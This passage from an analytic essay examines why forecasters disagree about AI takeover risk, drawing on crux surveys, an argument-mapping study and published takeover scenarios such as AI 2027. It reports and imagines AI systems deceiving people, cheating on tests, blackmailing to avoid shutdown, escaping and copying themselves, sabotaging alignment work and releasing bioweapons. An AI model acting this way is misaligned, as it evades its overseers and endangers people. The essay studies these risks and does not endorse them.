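VOI = P(yes) × D(forecast after yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast after no, forecast now)

where D is a measure of how far a new forecast p is from an old forecast q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

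The logarithms are to base 10, and D is zero if the forecast doesn't change.

For the concerned group, the most valuable question with an answer by 2030 was whether alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would change their minds. It asked whether at least three of five named researchers would say that they had halved their estimates of the risk. The participant called Riley started at 30% and thought there was a 20% chance that this would happen. If it did, Riley's forecast would fall to 15%. If it didn't, the forecast would have to rise to 33.8%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average out at the present one:

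0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 33.8% ≈ 30%

D is about 0.0265 for the fall to 15% and 0.0014 for the rise to 33.8%, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0265 + 0.8 × 0.0014, or about 0.0064. The most any question could be worth to Riley, who is at 30%, is about 0.265, the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The question about alignment researchers is worth 2.4% of that.

This figure is so small partly because the scale is logarithmic. In percentage points, Riley expects the answer to move the forecast by 6 points on average, while certainty would move it by 42, so by this measure the question is worth 14% of certainty. The institute's percentages are useful for comparing questions, but a question with a low score can still be useful.

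Value of discrimination is the size of two people's disagreement now minus the size they can expect once they know the answer to a question, so a negative score means they will probably end up further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it by pairing Riley with a sceptic called Claire, whose forecast was one in a billion. Claire would not change her forecast whatever the alignment researchers said. If the researchers became less worried, the gap between Riley and Claire would fall from 30 points to 15. Otherwise, it would grow to 33.8.

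Riley and Claire also disagree about which answer is more likely, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. Riley's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and Claire's 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The mean is about 1 to 20, or a probability of 4.8%. Since the answer will probably be no, the expected gap is about 33 points, and on the institute's logarithmic scale their disagreement grows by 10.3%. (The only sceptic with a forecast of one in a billion later called it a typing error and changed it to one in a million. By the same formula, that makes very little difference to the result.)

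The question most valuable to the concerned group was therefore the least useful of those tested for bringing the two groups together. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would ignore the alignment researchers' change of mind. The sceptics' most valuable question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. Both groups would thus learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is because participants expect that anything that persuaded people whose reasoning they trust would probably persuade them too. They doubt that it is mainly deference.

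### Questions that would change minds

The sceptics' second most valuable question, after the one about other superforecasters, was whether a panel of top superforecasters would, in 2030, be more than 90% confident that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. The median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.75% if the answer were yes and 0.19% if it were no. (These medians can come from different people, so they don't have to average to the group's overall forecast.) The median concerned participant would stay at 25% either way.

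Of the top questions, this one is closest to "could they", but it is about killing everyone, and AI systems could take over without doing that. Sceptics often said that a few people would survive almost anything. New weapons would weaken that objection but would be much less relevant to a sceptic who doubts that AI systems could run a country.

The sceptics would also learn from seeing an AI system decide on its own to swing an election and succeed, or a developer shut down an expensive system because it had sought power. But neither event would separate doubts about ability from doubts about motive. Swinging an election, for example, would demonstrate both, so a sceptic who became more worried might previously have doubted either.

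One question asked whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. If there were, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%. Such a solution would give people a way to build systems that didn't want to take over, but it wouldn't make advanced AI any less capable. Whether AI would want to take over is therefore extremely important to the concerned group. The median participant in each group gave such a solution only a 5% chance, but the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would stay at 0.10% whether or not it was found.

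General progress in AI made surprisingly little difference to participants' views of AI risk. The median participant in each group would learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether AI systems had independently written successful apps and published academic review articles, or whether American economic growth had averaged 4% a year.

Participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which would be a strong sign of extremely capable AI. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 2%. When they imagined such growth, ten of the 22 participants became more worried, eight became less worried and four left their forecasts unchanged. Among the sceptics, five became more worried, two became less worried and four did not change their forecasts. Nearly all the participants should have become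 more worried if doubts about capability were the main reason for low forecasts. Some said that an economy growing so fast would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI, and one concerned participant pointed out that humanity would already have survived a year with such systems.

No question came close to settling the disagreement. The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether testers would find AI able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, and its answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap. This is partly because a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 1% or higher, since that alone would put the present forecast above 0.1%. The participants also never said how they would react to several surprises together, which might change their forecasts much more than any one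 of them would.

These figures need some caution, partly because each group had only 11 people. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the samples at random to test the effect of chance, many of the rankings changed. The answers also depended on how long people thought. In one question, participants imagined two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. With about ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said this would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37%. With an hour and a slightly more careful version of the question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's original forecast. If people can't reliably predict their own reactions, lists of their cruxes are only approximate.

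### Deaths, misery and control

The institute asked about several other bad outcomes, and the gap between the groups varied widely from one outcome to another. The table gives the median forecasts for events before 2100.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
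| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of people within five years | 32% | 1% |
| Most people become miserable, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Most people become miserable because of AI, without people intending it | 1% | 2.5% |

"Miserable" here means that at least half the population of 2023 remains and the median person rates their life below 4 out of 10.

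The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics', but its median for the deaths of more than 60% of humanity is only 32 times theirs. On a logarithmic scale, the second gap is about a third smaller. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would kill the last survivors, which matters much more for extinction than for takeover. A factor of 32 is still very large, and Rosenberg and colleagues rightly conclude that the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

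Sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group about a world in which people survive but live badly. This doesn't show that sceptics thought takeover with survivors was more likely. Concerned participants had assigned much of their probability to extinction, which left less for other outcomes, and widespread misery could have causes other than takeover.

When the institute combined extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being into one category, the concerned group's forecast was 35% for this century and 40% for the next thousand years. The sceptics' forecasts were 7.6% and 30%. Much of what looks like disagreement about whether AI will do terrible harm is disagreement about when, because the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics spread it over the whole period. But the combined category also includes deliberate human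 misuse, so it doesn't show that the groups nearly agree about AI systems acting against human wishes.

The survey's categories sorted futures by how many people survived and how happy they were, not by who was in charge, so none described takeover as such. A future in which AI systems took control permanently and looked after everyone very well would belong in the category for powerful AI, no mass death and well-being above 8 out of 10. The concerned group gave that category 38% and the sceptics 13.5%. Nobody knows how much of either figure consists of futures in which people have lost control.

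The institute came closest to asking about takeover when it asked in what year AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. For this to count, AI had to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they thought displacement less than 50% likely. The other eight presumably thought AI would more likely than not gain this much power eventually, though some may have pictured people handing it over willingly.

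The gap of 405 years is more striking because both groups expected "powerful AI" this century, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay afterwards. The last few per cent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars. AI might also need physical skills to control resources, and develop them much more slowly than mental ones. Or people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, which the median sceptic gave about a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 4%.

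### Arguments from a podcast

Koçak and colleagues analysed what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast, using transcripts of episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Many AI researchers and executives have appeared on the long-running interview programme. Unlike the institute, which had to persuade 22 people to take part in a long exercise, they did not need to recruit anyone. They aimed to help people watching the debate understand it, whether or not the speakers ever agreed.

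In this study, two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently read a summary of each guest's statements about AI and break the arguments into conclusions and premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compares the results with the source and produces a final version. The models label each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also add premises that the speaker left unsaid but the argument seems to need.

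This process produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. In each contradictory pair, they looked for premises that could not both be true. They also tried to identify "root" conflicts, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

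Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0%, value judgements 11.1% and definitions about 4%. Koçak and colleagues compared these shares with how often speakers used each type of premise. Causal claims were 28.6% of all the premises in these arguments, so they were somewhat overrepresented among the disagreements. Forecasts were only 10.7% of the premises, which makes them the most disputed type relative to how often they were used. Present facts were underrepresented, at 38.6% of the premises but about half that share of the root disagreements.

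One pair consists of Yann LeCun, who argues that people can manage the risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Yampolskiy compares the search for such a guarantee to the search for a perpetual motion machine. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good AI systems will counter bad ones, much as spam filters block junk email. The models found three root disagreements between them:

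- whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the history of people developing countermeasures to new technologies applies to risks that allow no second chance

Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mostly about whether people could keep AI under control as it develops, which falls mainly under the question "would people fail to stop them". LeCun also doubts that anyone could hold a decisive advantage for long, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry. That doubt is closer to the question "could they". Two specialists who disagree on a single topic can therefore disagree on more than one of the three questions.

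Koçak and colleagues see a split between "design" and "emergence" across the whole debate. Optimists tend to regard AI as something engineers design, whose behaviour they can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as emerging from a process its makers don't fully understand, with abilities and failures that nobody foresees. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. The most common optimistic reply, made by ten, was that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence. Other optimists argued that AI would lack the drives that might make it dangerous, because it is designed rather than evolved.

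These optimistic arguments concern whether superintelligence will arrive soon and what it would want. Neither argument is that people would defeat a hostile superintelligence. The full catalogue contains 38 optimistic arguments and 32 pessimistic ones, so it may well include that argument, but Koçak and colleagues don't describe it among the main ones.

There are good reasons to treat the percentages cautiously. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection, which also covers topics such as jobs, depend on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The models supply these premises by assuming that the speaker's argument is coherent, but people talking for hours on a podcast aren't always coherent. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and found nothing invented, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. That is reassuring about the extraction,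 but the 40.1% figure also depends on the models' later judgements about which premises conflict and which conflicts are roots. Those judgements are harder, and experienced philosophers might disagree about many of them.

The podcast's guests are also an unusual sample, and their public arguments may not be the reasons they hold their views, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who distrusts all predictions of catastrophe may argue about chip supplies instead because it makes for better conversation. Two guests who never met might also have quickly resolved an apparent disagreement by clarifying what they meant.

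The more important limitation for the question of takeover is that the categories don't separate claims about AI's abilities from claims about its motives. "A superintelligence could overpower every army" and "training will give AI systems goals that nobody intended" both count as causal claims. Readers therefore can't tell from the headline figure of 40.1% how many of the causal disagreements are about ability and how many are about motive.

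Koçak and colleagues note that their findings match the institute's on one point: people on opposite sides of this debate mostly have similar values but different expectations. This is plausible for extinction, which almost everyone opposes. It may be less true of takeover, since some of the institute's participants saw nothing necessarily bad in AI displacing humans, and a question only about deaths and collapse would not show how many others agreed.

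### Where takeover fits among the causes

The Forecasting Research Institute names four long-term expectations that drive the disagreement:

- when AI will far surpass people in every field that matters
- how often AI systems will end up with goals that could lead them to wipe out humanity
- whether an advanced AI would still find it hard to kill everyone
- how well society will deal with the dangers

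How long it takes AI to far surpass humans and how hard it would be to kill everyone both affect whether AIs could take over. Their goals affect whether they would, and society's response determines whether people would fail to stop them. The institute did not estimate how much of the gap each factor explains.

Timing probably accounts for a large part of the disagreement. If AI doesn't far surpass people until the 2400s, it cannot overpower them this century, whatever its goals. So when the question is about the years before 2100, a disagreement about timing is a disagreement about whether AI could take over, but not about whether a vastly superior system would win. A scenario that starts with a superintelligence and describes how it defeats humanity gives a sceptic no reason to expect superintelligence sooner.

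Rosenberg and colleagues also think that differing views about AI systems' goals explain a significant amount of the disagreement. Concerned participants argued that AI systems with almost any aim would benefit from gaining resources and removing people who might interfere. Sceptics replied that this was possible but that nobody had shown it to be likely. One asked why anyone in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach on Earth. Another, Gus, put the chance that AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought that some other sceptics would consider this too high.

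Even Gus's doubt cannot by itself produce a typical sceptic's forecast. Someone certain that advanced AI would seek human extinction would give that a probability less than seven times Gus's, while the groups' median forecasts differ by a factor of about 170. The rest of the gap must come from other disagreements, such as when AI will be capable enough, whether it could kill everyone and whether people would stop it.

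Some sceptics were much closer to accepting takeover than their forecasts suggest. One wrote, "When we get to vastly superintelligent AI, of course it will take power." This sceptic expected such AI to have learned human values from its training and from earlier AI systems, so the outcome could still be good. Another, called Flint, asked why people assumed that AI would kill everyone when it might subjugate them or cooperate with them on unequal terms. Flint meant this as a reason to think extinction unlikely, but most people who worry about takeover would say subjugation is what they fear.

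The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A reader of the institute's post suggested that this difference might have less to do with temperament than with the positions themselves, since people who predict something unprecedented have to explain how it could happen, while their opponents can point out that it never has. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even if one side can't avoid making them.

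It isn't clear how a detailed takeover story would affect people who think like the sceptics. When the institute asked the concerned group to summarise the sceptics' best arguments, one participant mentioned the lack of a very concrete story in which everybody dies. Another said that a story showing how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a forecast. Both summaries may be accurate, for different sceptics. A good story would answer the first objection, but it wouldn't persuade people who don't think stories are evidence.

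On this evidence, whether AI could take over is one of several sources of disagreement, and no study has tested it as a crux. Sceptics' clearest doubts about AI's ability were about when it will be capable enough and whether it could kill everyone. They said less about whether a much more capable system could gain lasting control, and most expected AI to have that much power eventually. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that disbelief in takeover explains their low forecasts, because people who accept that AI might rule in 2450 may still find the idea absurd for 2050.

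A proper test would ask participants to forecast takeover itself, whether or not anyone dies. They would estimate the chance that AI systems of a stated ability, if they tried, would gain lasting control by a stated year. Participants would also estimate how much knowing the answer would change their overall forecast. The institute concentrated on questions that would be resolved by 2030, and this one probably won't be. Participants could still answer it hypothetically, as they did when they imagined an economy growing by 15% a year.

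## People for whom takeover is not the deciding question

How much several authors worry about AI doesn't follow from whether they think it could take control. Some expect AI to become extremely powerful but see little danger in it, while others see great danger without expecting any AI system to turn on people.

### AI that would not try

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%, leaving aside deliberate misuse. They argue that even a superhuman AI system would be easier to control than a person, because training gives developers so much influence over its goals.

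Pope and Belrose begin by comparing AI developers to parents. Parents can't see or edit what happens in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most children still grow up to be reasonably kind. AI developers can inspect and change every number in a model. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes their claim that this makes secret plotting difficult. The training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to improve the system's performance. If part of the network were used to plan a murder, gradient descent would tend to convert that part to something more useful. Developers can also run an experiment many times, resetting the system's memory so that it can't adapt to them.

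One reply, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, points out that having all the numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow. Byrnes doubts the comparison with children because he attributes human kindness mostly to innate drives that nobody knows how to write down. He also expects future AI to keep learning as it works, so a system in use would differ somewhat from the one its developers tested. Belrose answers that developers could include continued learning in their tests.

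Byrnes's more relevant objection is that takeover is likely even if AI is technically easy to control. He expects somebody to build a system driven to achieve some goal, perhaps because they want to win a war or get rich, or because they think it wrong to create minds with no aspirations of their own. The outcome then depends on whether defenders can contain such systems. Belrose tentatively expects that they can, since well-meaning people have mostly kept dangerous people in check. Their disagreement is then about the balance between attack and defence, which depends partly on what AI could do. So even people who expect AI to be obedient can't entirely ignore what AI could do, unless they expect everyone to build obedient AI.

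Some later evidence supports Pope and Belrose. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that several leading models of early 2025 cheated on tests or deceived people, and that most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with fairly simple additions to its training data, and Leike says such misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" in its tests from September 2025. But he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models do, and he calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. He adds that it would be easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude, which is close to what worries Byrnes.

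Views about AI's goals can also change a forecast a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress in alignment research. He is hopeful about using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, largely because he finds current models better aligned than he expected, not because he thinks AI is too weak to take over.

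Adrià Garriga-Alonso is a more complicated case, because his confidence that alignment will succeed depends partly on a belief about whether AI could take over. He gave up a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment, and in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he describes today's AI systems as "really nice and somewhat naive". But Transformer quotes him as saying that alignment is easier than people expected because researchers can fail many times and recover. He thinks they can recover because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is wrong about that, it could be impossible to recover from even one failure.

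These optimists wrote before July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hanania's *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?* (2026) compares most such incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison is a fair defence of the safeguards, which developers can put back, but a weaker defence of the view that AI won't try to take over, since a system that is harmless only behind safeguards doesn't have harmless goals. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes what seems a sensible middle position, that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

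### Danger without rogue AI

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the debate puts too much weight on whether superintelligence would escape human control. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines use it.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help release it. The AI does as it is told. Developers could train their systems to refuse, but armies and many open-source groups would want systems without such limits, and others could remove them. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars making an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nobody knows whether such a virus can exist, but in the 2000s researchers accidentally created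 a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice.

The cultist is a realistic example, too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, made several attacks with chemical and biological weapons. The attacks killed dozens, but according to one historian, police found that the cult had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have so far lacked.

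The idea behind the example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some technology may be cheap, easy to make and able to destroy civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Another candidate is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nielsen's argument requires AI that is extremely good at science, but it doesn't require AI systems to act together, evade shutdown or do without human labour, so a sceptic who rejects those further premises can still accept it.

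Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies deal with dangers as they appear, for example by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material, sending in the police and using AI for defence. He expects this to work well in the short term but to become much less reliable if discoveries come faster than institutions can adapt. He is right that defence may be harder than attack, but a recipe for ruin may not exist. He describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely that one exists, while Nielsen thinks one probably does. Neither could prove his case. They disagree about how dangerous undiscovered technology is, and learning whether AI could take over would not settle that.

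Some invented numbers show how little takeover can matter to someone with Nielsen's worry. Suppose a person puts the chance of takeover at 0.2% and the chance that people will use AI to cause a catastrophe, if there is no takeover, at 10%. The total is

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.10 ≈ 10.2%

Proof that takeover was impossible would lower it only to 10%. This person belongs among the concerned, but agrees with the sceptics about takeover.

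Nielsen also claims that many people dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it's easy to see how this could happen. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study thought deliberate extinction by AI far more likely than extinction by people using AI. If worried people present the danger mainly as rogue AI, anyone who doubts rogue AI will naturally think there isn't much left to worry about. Nielsen doesn't say that AI will stay under control, but he objects to treating control as the fundamental question, partly because he thinks alignment research makes powerful AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities closer.

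### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that existing trends and incentives could cause people to gradually lose their influence over the main systems of society. This catastrophe would not require a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which AI becomes capable enough for wide use and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. People could lose political influence in a similar way, because a government that gets its taxes from automated firms and keeps order with machines has less reason to care what its citizens want. No single system or event causes the outcome, so there is no obvious thing to switch off, and much of the protection has to come from managing how society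 uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Such an outcome still counts as a takeover if people want control back. But it doesn't require AI systems to seek control, so multiplying the answers to "could they", "would they" and "would people fail to stop them" leaves it out. Someone who is certain that AI systems wouldn't seek control would get zero, but may still expect humanity to lose control.

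The weak point of gradual scenarios is that people might not let them happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People who have lost their jobs still have votes, at least for a time, and could use them to tax or restrict AI long before they became powerless. But a country that restricted AI might fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination as well as regulation, which suggests they don't expect voters in one country to solve the problem alone. This dispute is mainly about politics, so evidence that AI systems are obedient wouldn't do much to settle it.

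### Welcoming successors

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, expects AI to succeed humanity and doesn't think this has to be bad. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession by digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. His reasons were that humanity has no single authority that could prevent it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He suggested that people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

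Sutton is at least as confident in his forecast as most concerned people are in theirs. He disagrees with them about the last of Carlsmith's six premises, that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe. A more convincing takeover story is unlikely to change his view, because he already expects something like that ending. The 2023 study found that other people also see nothing necessarily bad in it.

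This disagreement about values still depends partly on facts. A person might welcome conscious, curious successors but be appalled by machines that filled the world with something pointless. Evidence about what goals training produces would matter a great deal to that person, even if evidence about AI's power didn't. Others object to any future that people didn't choose, however admirable the successors, and no discovery about AI is likely to change their minds.

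Byrnes thinks few people would accept human extinction as the next step in evolution, but that those who do might deliberately build AI that nobody controls, even if control were easy. If he is right, this rare view could increase the risk for everyone.

### Putting present harms first

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, object to a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws, and researchers and the public can attend to only so many problems. A focus on rogue superintelligence could therefore take time and attention away from work on surveillance, disinformation, biased systems and lost jobs, but they think work on these known harms doesn't hinder work on existential risk. Researchers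 have tested experimentally whether warnings about extinction really distract people from other harms.

As an example of how the priorities could conflict, they say that limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a system from escaping human control, but could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Nielsen's example of the cultist gives a reason to want such limits even if no AI system ever goes rogue, so the choice isn't simply between addressing present harms and preventing rogue AI.

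The case for putting present harms first depends on takeover more than it might seem to. Richards and colleagues call extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely and compare it to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but gets little public money because the chance is so low. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% would reject that comparison. Richards and colleagues also name "checkpoints" that would make the risk more pressing, such as the full automation of mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, or governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. Their priorities would presumably change if the world passed enough of these. So their argument depends a good deal on whether AI could do without people and whether it could kill them.

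Those checkpoints suit the danger they have in mind, a machine that exterminates people. The checkpoints would be less useful against AI systems that governed through human institutions while people kept the power stations running, or against a cult that needed only a laboratory.

Part of their case holds however capable AI becomes. Defences against AI-assisted fraud and manipulation protect people now, and might also help if a superintelligence tried to manipulate them into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. A person can support that work without having any view on takeover, though the work may not be enough.

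### Who still needs an answer about takeover

People can reject the idea that AI systems will seize power and still be concerned about AI risk because they find Nielsen or Kulveit and colleagues convincing. Thinking that AI could seize power doesn't always make people concerned. Pope and Belrose, for example, accept that superhuman AI is possible but expect developers to keep it obedient. Sutton isn't worried even though he is certain that AI will end up in charge. But someone who regards losing control as a catastrophe in itself will consider the risk high if they think takeover is likely.

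Takeover remains decisive for people whose worry is almost entirely about rogue AI, as it seems to have been for much of the concerned group in 2023. They would lose most of their fear of extinction if they became convinced that AI systems could never gain control. Takeover could also be decisive for sceptics who already think that advanced AI would seek power and that people would respond badly, and who doubt only that the AI could win. A good account of how AI might win would be most useful to these sceptics. It is unclear from the work discussed here how many of them there are, and most of the sceptics in the 2023 study had other doubts as well.

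## What takeover scenarios are written to do

Sceptics who doubt only that AI systems could win can reasonably ask how it would happen. Several writers have produced takeover scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how AI systems might come to control the world. Some of these writers had other purposes than answering the sceptics, though, and a scenario that serves one purpose well can serve another badly.

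### Four uses and four standards

The most modest use of a scenario is to show that at least one path to takeover is coherent. The story has to get from the present to AI control without a step that contradicts physics, its own assumptions or what we know about how people behave, but it doesn't have to be likely. A critic who finds such a step has refuted only that story. If nobody finds one, the author has answered people who call takeover impossible, but not people who already gave it a 1% chance.

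A forecast must meet a higher standard, because its author claims that events will go roughly as described. It should give dates and probabilities so that people can score it afterwards. Each added detail makes the forecast easier to check but less likely to be right as a whole. Readers often find the more detailed version more believable, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

Scenarios can also help people find out where they disagree. Instead of having to accept or reject the whole claim that "AI will take over", a reader of a twenty-step scenario can accept the first eight steps and reject the ninth. Even a scenario that is quite wrong can be useful for this, as long as it is specific. It succeeds if people who reject it can point to the step they reject and learn how much of the conclusion depends on that step.

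Finally, a story can make an abstract danger imaginable. To do this well, it has to give readers an accurate idea of the danger, not just frighten them. For example, someone who has learned to watch for robots with guns may not notice an AI system that governs by giving good advice.

### Four shorter stories

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone was probably wrong, and he wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to correct it. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe. In the second, training produces influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, which come to dominate AI systems until there are sudden breakdowns.

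The post is good at helping readers imagine a less familiar danger. It would be a poor forecast because readers couldn't score its accuracy, and it doesn't explain to sceptics how software could defeat an army.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen did nearly the opposite in the 2022 short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World". He imagined a sudden takeover using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them larger. A system in a company's training run comes to identify with Clippy, the paperclip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office, and with stories about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It escapes onto the internet, copies itself to other computers and destroys humanity. Gwern was trying to show that the scenario is coherent, so a critic should ask whether the research he relies on supports each step, but needn't ask whether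 the whole sequence is likely.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, presented "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) as a nightmare, not a prediction. Filan (2026) discussed it in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote a longer scenario called *AI 2027*. As Lifland remembers the plot, a misaligned AI releases a biological weapon for which it already has vaccines, then gives them only to countries that agree to help it. This addresses sceptics' objection that AI systems need human labour, because the survivors have a strong reason to keep working.

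In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable secretly gets copies of itself out of its developer's control and acquires money and human helpers. It then releases an engineered disease and makes itself indispensable to the survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the result but not the steps, so it would be unfair to grade the story as a forecast. A reasonable test is whether it gives readers the right idea of what to guard against.

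### How *AI 2027* was written

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is much longer and more detailed than these stories. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published a scenario that correctly predicted, among other things, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on AI chip exports. Lifland told Filan that many people talked about AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out what it would look like, and that he and his co-authors wanted to do so.

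AI 2027 gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". The team began with mid-2025, wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the parts of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 readers. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They warn that the later part is much less certain, because by then AI is speeding up AI research.

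Even a forecaster who only wants to be accurate can't simply write down the most likely event for each month. Lifland's example is a world in which something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely event in any month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But the chance of at least one such event in three years is

1 − 0.97^36 ≈ 67%

so a story made up of the most likely months would be an unlikely story. The authors therefore included some surprises, and Lifland suspects they included too few.

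*AI 2027* is partly a forecast and partly a demonstration that such a story can be coherent, and readers can easily lose track of which part is which. The timing, the AI's misalignment and the extent of government involvement were meant as best guesses. But Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AI ends up with only a 10% or 20% chance, and he described the safety techniques in the story as an "existence proof" of something plausible.

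The story came before some of the modelling published with it. Lifland said that the forecasts of computing power were ready early and went straight into the story. The models of when AI would reach superhuman coding and how fast it would then improve came later, and mainly explained what the authors already thought. Moving the key events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

### The two endings

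In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems to do AI research. Early in 2027, China steals one of these systems, and its leading company is soon only a few months behind. OpenBrain's AI becomes superhuman at coding in March and surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task by December. One of the intermediate systems, Agent-4, cares about continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, but not about the written principles it is supposed to follow.

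The company gets a warning when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a rival two months behind.

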